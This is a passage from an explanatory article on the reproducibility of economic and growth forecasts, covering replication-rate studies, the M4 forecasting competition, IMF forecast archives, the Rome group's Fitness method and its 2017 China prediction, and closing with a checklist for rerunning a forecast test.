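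More recent papers have higher reproduction rates. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a much larger project published in *Nature*, covers 110 articles from 2022 and 2023. Independent teams reproduced about 85 percent of the published results. The researchers regard this rate as an optimistic upper bound because all the articles came from leading journals that enforce data and code sharing.

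The teams also reanalysed the same data with other reasonable choices, such as different control variables. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72 percent remained significant in the same direction. The share was 64 percent when the teams changed the sample and 45 percent when they changed how they measured the outcome. Growth forecasters make similar choices when they drop countries or decide between total GDP and GDP per capita.

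When the teams used new data, 87 percent of the significant estimates held up. That rate is surprisingly high, perhaps because the new data were often later rounds of the same survey. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 55 percent of 274 claims from 164 papers held up when researchers tested them on new evidence. Those papers were older and covered several other fields, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

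Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, measured how much the available material matters. They drew a random sample of 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and could get the original researchers' data for only about a quarter. The table shows how often they reproduced the results:

| What the checkers had | Papers | Exactly reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
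|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Neither, so they rebuilt the dataset from its sources | 40 | 11% | 38% |

A result counted as approximately reproduced if its statistics came within 15 percent of the published ones (and p-values within 0.05). That margin is too wide for comparing forecasters. In the 2017 comparison with the IMF, the Selective Predictability Scheme (SPS) had an RMSE of 2.64 against the IMF's 3.05. A reproduction that gave SPS an RMSE of 3.03 would still count as approximate, even though SPS would have lost almost all of its advantage. The MAEs were 2.01 and 2.03 respectively, so checking which forecaster was more accurate on that measure requires agreement to the second decimal place.

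### Two teams and one award-winning method

Boylan and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2003 forecasting paper by Miller and Williams that had won a prize from the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The paper was about seasonal factors. If sales in December are usually 30 percent above trend, December's factor is 1.3. Estimates of these factors are noisy, so Miller and Williams shrank them towards 1 in two ways and reported more accurate forecasts.

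Two teams worked on the same 55 monthly series, one in MATLAB and the other in Excel. After several rounds of corrections, their results were close. Of 60 error figures, 23 still differed, by 0.5 to 5 percent, and these differences disappeared when both teams used the same smoothing parameters. But both teams' results were very different from the published ones.

The article had left out several details, including how to start the smoothing calculation and whether to move the forecast origin forward. One team at first picked the smoothing method with the lowest out-of-sample error, which can turn test outcomes into training data, while the other team used the in-sample error. For one series, Excel's optimiser also stopped at a poor solution and reported it as the best.

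The corrected results supported only part of the original conclusion. Over all 55 series, one shrinkage method still improved the forecasts, but by 0.4 to 5.2 percent instead of the published 1.6 to 6.7 percent. The other method made them worse at longer horizons. The differences between the two teams' software were thus about as large as the improvement the teams were trying to measure.

Replications of forecasting studies are rare. Boylan and colleagues cite a survey in which only 8.4 percent of empirical forecasting papers from 1996 to 2008 were replications or extensions of earlier work. About a fifth of the original papers' findings did not hold up.

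### Forecasting competitions

A reimplemented method can fail because the people who reimplemented it made a mistake, and the original researchers will usually say this is what happened. The Rome group made this objection when Hidalgo's group gave Fitness a poor score in 2017. In 1979, after Spyros Makridakis reported that simple forecasting methods were at least as accurate as sophisticated ones, statisticians replied that he and his co-author did not know how to use the sophisticated methods. As Makridakis recalls in Foresight's *M4 Competition*, this led him to organise the first "M" competition.

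In a forecasting competition, the organisers hold back the end of each series, entrants forecast it with methods they know well, and the organisers score every entry against the same outcomes. The fourth Makridakis competition, M4, began in 2018 with 100,000 series and ten standard benchmark methods whose code was public. Makridakis wanted most entries to meet Boylan and colleagues' standard of reproducibility.

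The public repository *M4 methods* holds the data and the forecasts from all 49 valid entries, though some entrants did not share their code. Anyone can therefore recalculate the scores, even for methods they cannot run. The organisers also withheld each series' starting date until after the competition, which made it harder for entrants to identify a series and look up its later values.

The same design would suit the dispute over export scores. The Rome group and Hidalgo's group could each submit five-year forecasts for the same countries, and a third party could score them. Neither group could then accuse the other of running its method incorrectly. But both groups have studied national growth for years and already know past outcomes, so they would have to forecast years that have not happened yet.

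### The IMF's archive and the Rome group's code

The IMF's forecasts fail the simplest reproducibility check because they rest largely on judgement, but outsiders can still score them using its archive. *IMF WEO Macroeconomic Forecasts Panel Dataset (MFPD)* (Echcharfi, 2024) combines the IMF's forecasts of growth, inflation and current accounts since 1990 into a single file. Old editions, including the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Database April 1999* (1999), are still online, so a researcher can check the file against what the IMF published at the time.

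The archive has some gaps. Echcharfi's file covers growth in total GDP, so a test of GDP per capita needs either the dated editions or a population forecast. According to the IMF's *World Economic and Financial Surveys* (2020), the April 2020 edition covered only six indicators because of the pandemic, including growth in GDP per capita but not its level. The January and July updates forecast only two years ahead for selected economies, so a five-year test has to use an April or October edition. The test also has to name the edition, which Ye and colleagues did not do for the IMF figures in their patent study.

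The Rome group's method applies one rule to every country, so anyone can in principle calculate a forecast for any country and year, including forecasts the group never published. In practice, the forecast depends on how the researcher prepares the trade data.

Angelini and colleagues describe several steps in their 2024 paper besides smoothing the export table. They started from COMTRADE, the United Nations trade database, and reconciled the different values that exporters and importers often report for the same shipment. For 2017 the Fitness calculation had trouble converging, so they removed "monopolies", presumably products with a single exporter. For Technological Fitness they added two constants to the formula to stabilise it.

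The forecasting code is published, but the data are available only "on request". Requests may well succeed, but Chang and Li's experience suggests some caution. When a journal did not require replication files, Chang and Li obtained them for only 11 of 26 papers that used public data, even after searching websites and emailing the researchers.

A reader who rebuilds the dataset instead faces the case in the last row of the table above, where exact reproduction was rare. Angelini and colleagues used the World Bank's income series in constant 2017 dollars, which the World Bank has also since moved to 2021 dollars. The new price comparison changes countries' relative incomes, so it can change which past cases the SPS treats as similar.

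Independent teams have had mixed results with Fitness. Hidalgo's group did not reproduce the published ranking in 2017, but Ye and colleagues came fairly close to the Rome group's MAE for the SPS. Ye and colleagues may have used different windows and countries, so their result only roughly supports the method's reported error and does not confirm its lead over the IMF.

### Registering forecasts before the outcome

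A researcher can avoid most of these doubts by registering the forecasts, which means putting them in a dated public record before anyone knows the outcome. The World Economic Outlook (WEO) serves as such a record, though it was not designed as one. A researcher with a new method could do the same by publishing a file in 2026 that contains a growth forecast for every country to 2031, the benchmark's forecasts and the error measure.

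Researchers can also register predictions about a test's results. *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports ten predictions that the organisers registered two and a half months before M4 ended. At least six were right, two were partly right, one was wrong, and one needed more information to settle. Without this record, readers could not have known which results the organisers had expected, or that one of their predictions was wrong.

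Chang and Li wrote their plan for choosing and checking papers before they began the analysis, and this limited what they could change later. When they noticed that one of the 67 papers did not measure output by GDP and should not have been in the sample, they kept it in and disclosed the mistake. They also disclosed which analyses they had added after seeing the first results.

A group can register many forecasts and later cite only the best one, like White's newsletter swindler, so readers need to see everything the group registered. Registration also does not remove luck, because countries that share the same shocks over one five-year period together provide only one independent test.

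### Scoring the 2017 prediction about China

In September 2017, Pietronero and colleagues predicted "still some years of fast growth" for China, until its income caught up with its Fitness. They gave no growth rate or end date, so anyone who scores the prediction has to choose both. The period 2018 to 2022 is a natural choice because it matches the horizon of the group's other forecasts. According to official Chinese figures, total GDP grew by about 6.7 percent in 2018, 6.0 in 2019, 2.2 in 2020, 8.4 in 2021 and 3.0 in 2022. The annualised rate is 5.2 percent, or about 5 percent per person.

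Whether this was "fast" depends on the threshold. In the same note, Pietronero and colleagues call growth above 5 percent fast when discussing Brazil, and by that standard the prediction was about right. Pritchett and Summers, whose warning about China they were answering, used 6 percent for "super-rapid" growth. By that standard, China had one more such year, then a rebound from the pandemic.

The IMF gave numbers. RTTNews' *IMF Lifts China's Growth Outlook* reported in 2017 that the IMF expected growth to average 6.4 percent over 2018–2020. This was almost exactly right for the first two years, but the pandemic brought the three-year average down to 4.9 percent. In July 2018, the IMF published a forecast for each year to 2023, which allows a comparison over the five-year period:

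| Forecast for 2018–2022 | Annualised growth | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, July 2018 | 6.2% | +1.0 |
| Growth stays at its 2017 rate | 6.9% | +1.7 |
| Immediate fall to the world average | 2% | −3.2 |
| Rome group, September 2017 | "fast" | Depends on the threshold |

The IMF's was the closest of the three numerical forecasts, but it was published later, with ten more months of information than the Rome group had. China's record counts against the prediction of a sudden collapse in those years. Because the IMF and the Rome group both expected several years of fast growth, the record can't show whether Fitness added anything to what the IMF already expected.

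One country would prove little even if the forecasts had disagreed. The pandemic alone moved the five-year average by about a point, as much as the IMF's whole error. Chinese growth also depended on a political target. According to the Bank of Finland bulletin *IMF raises its growth forecast for China* (BOFIT, 2017), the IMF assumed that the government would keep supporting growth, especially through public investment, to double GDP between 2010 and 2020. A forecaster who simply assumed that China would meet the target would have done well in 2018 and 2019. The Rome group also favoured China as an example because it had already grown so fast, so it was not a random test of their theory.

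### What a reader needs to rerun a GDP forecast test

A table with one row for each country and forecast origin would settle many of the open questions about the Fitness comparison. With it, a reader could add a naive benchmark, check whether the IMF figures include inflation, and measure how closely the two methods' errors move together. To rerun the whole test, the reader needs:

- The data as the researchers downloaded them, with the date and the price base. Chang and Li recommend sharing the raw data as well as the processed version, so that others can study the effect of revisions.
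- The list of countries, with a reason for each one left out and the date on which the researchers fixed the list.
- The forecast origins and horizon, the date on which each forecaster's information ends, and the rule that keeps unfinished growth periods out of the past cases.
- The value of every setting, the years of data used to choose it, and the number of alternatives that the researchers tried.
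- Every forecast from the method and from each benchmark, next to the actual outcome, including the edition of the WEO and whether its figures are in constant prices.
- The code that turns the raw data into the final error figures, with the software versions, the order in which to run the files, the expected running time and the seed for any random numbers.
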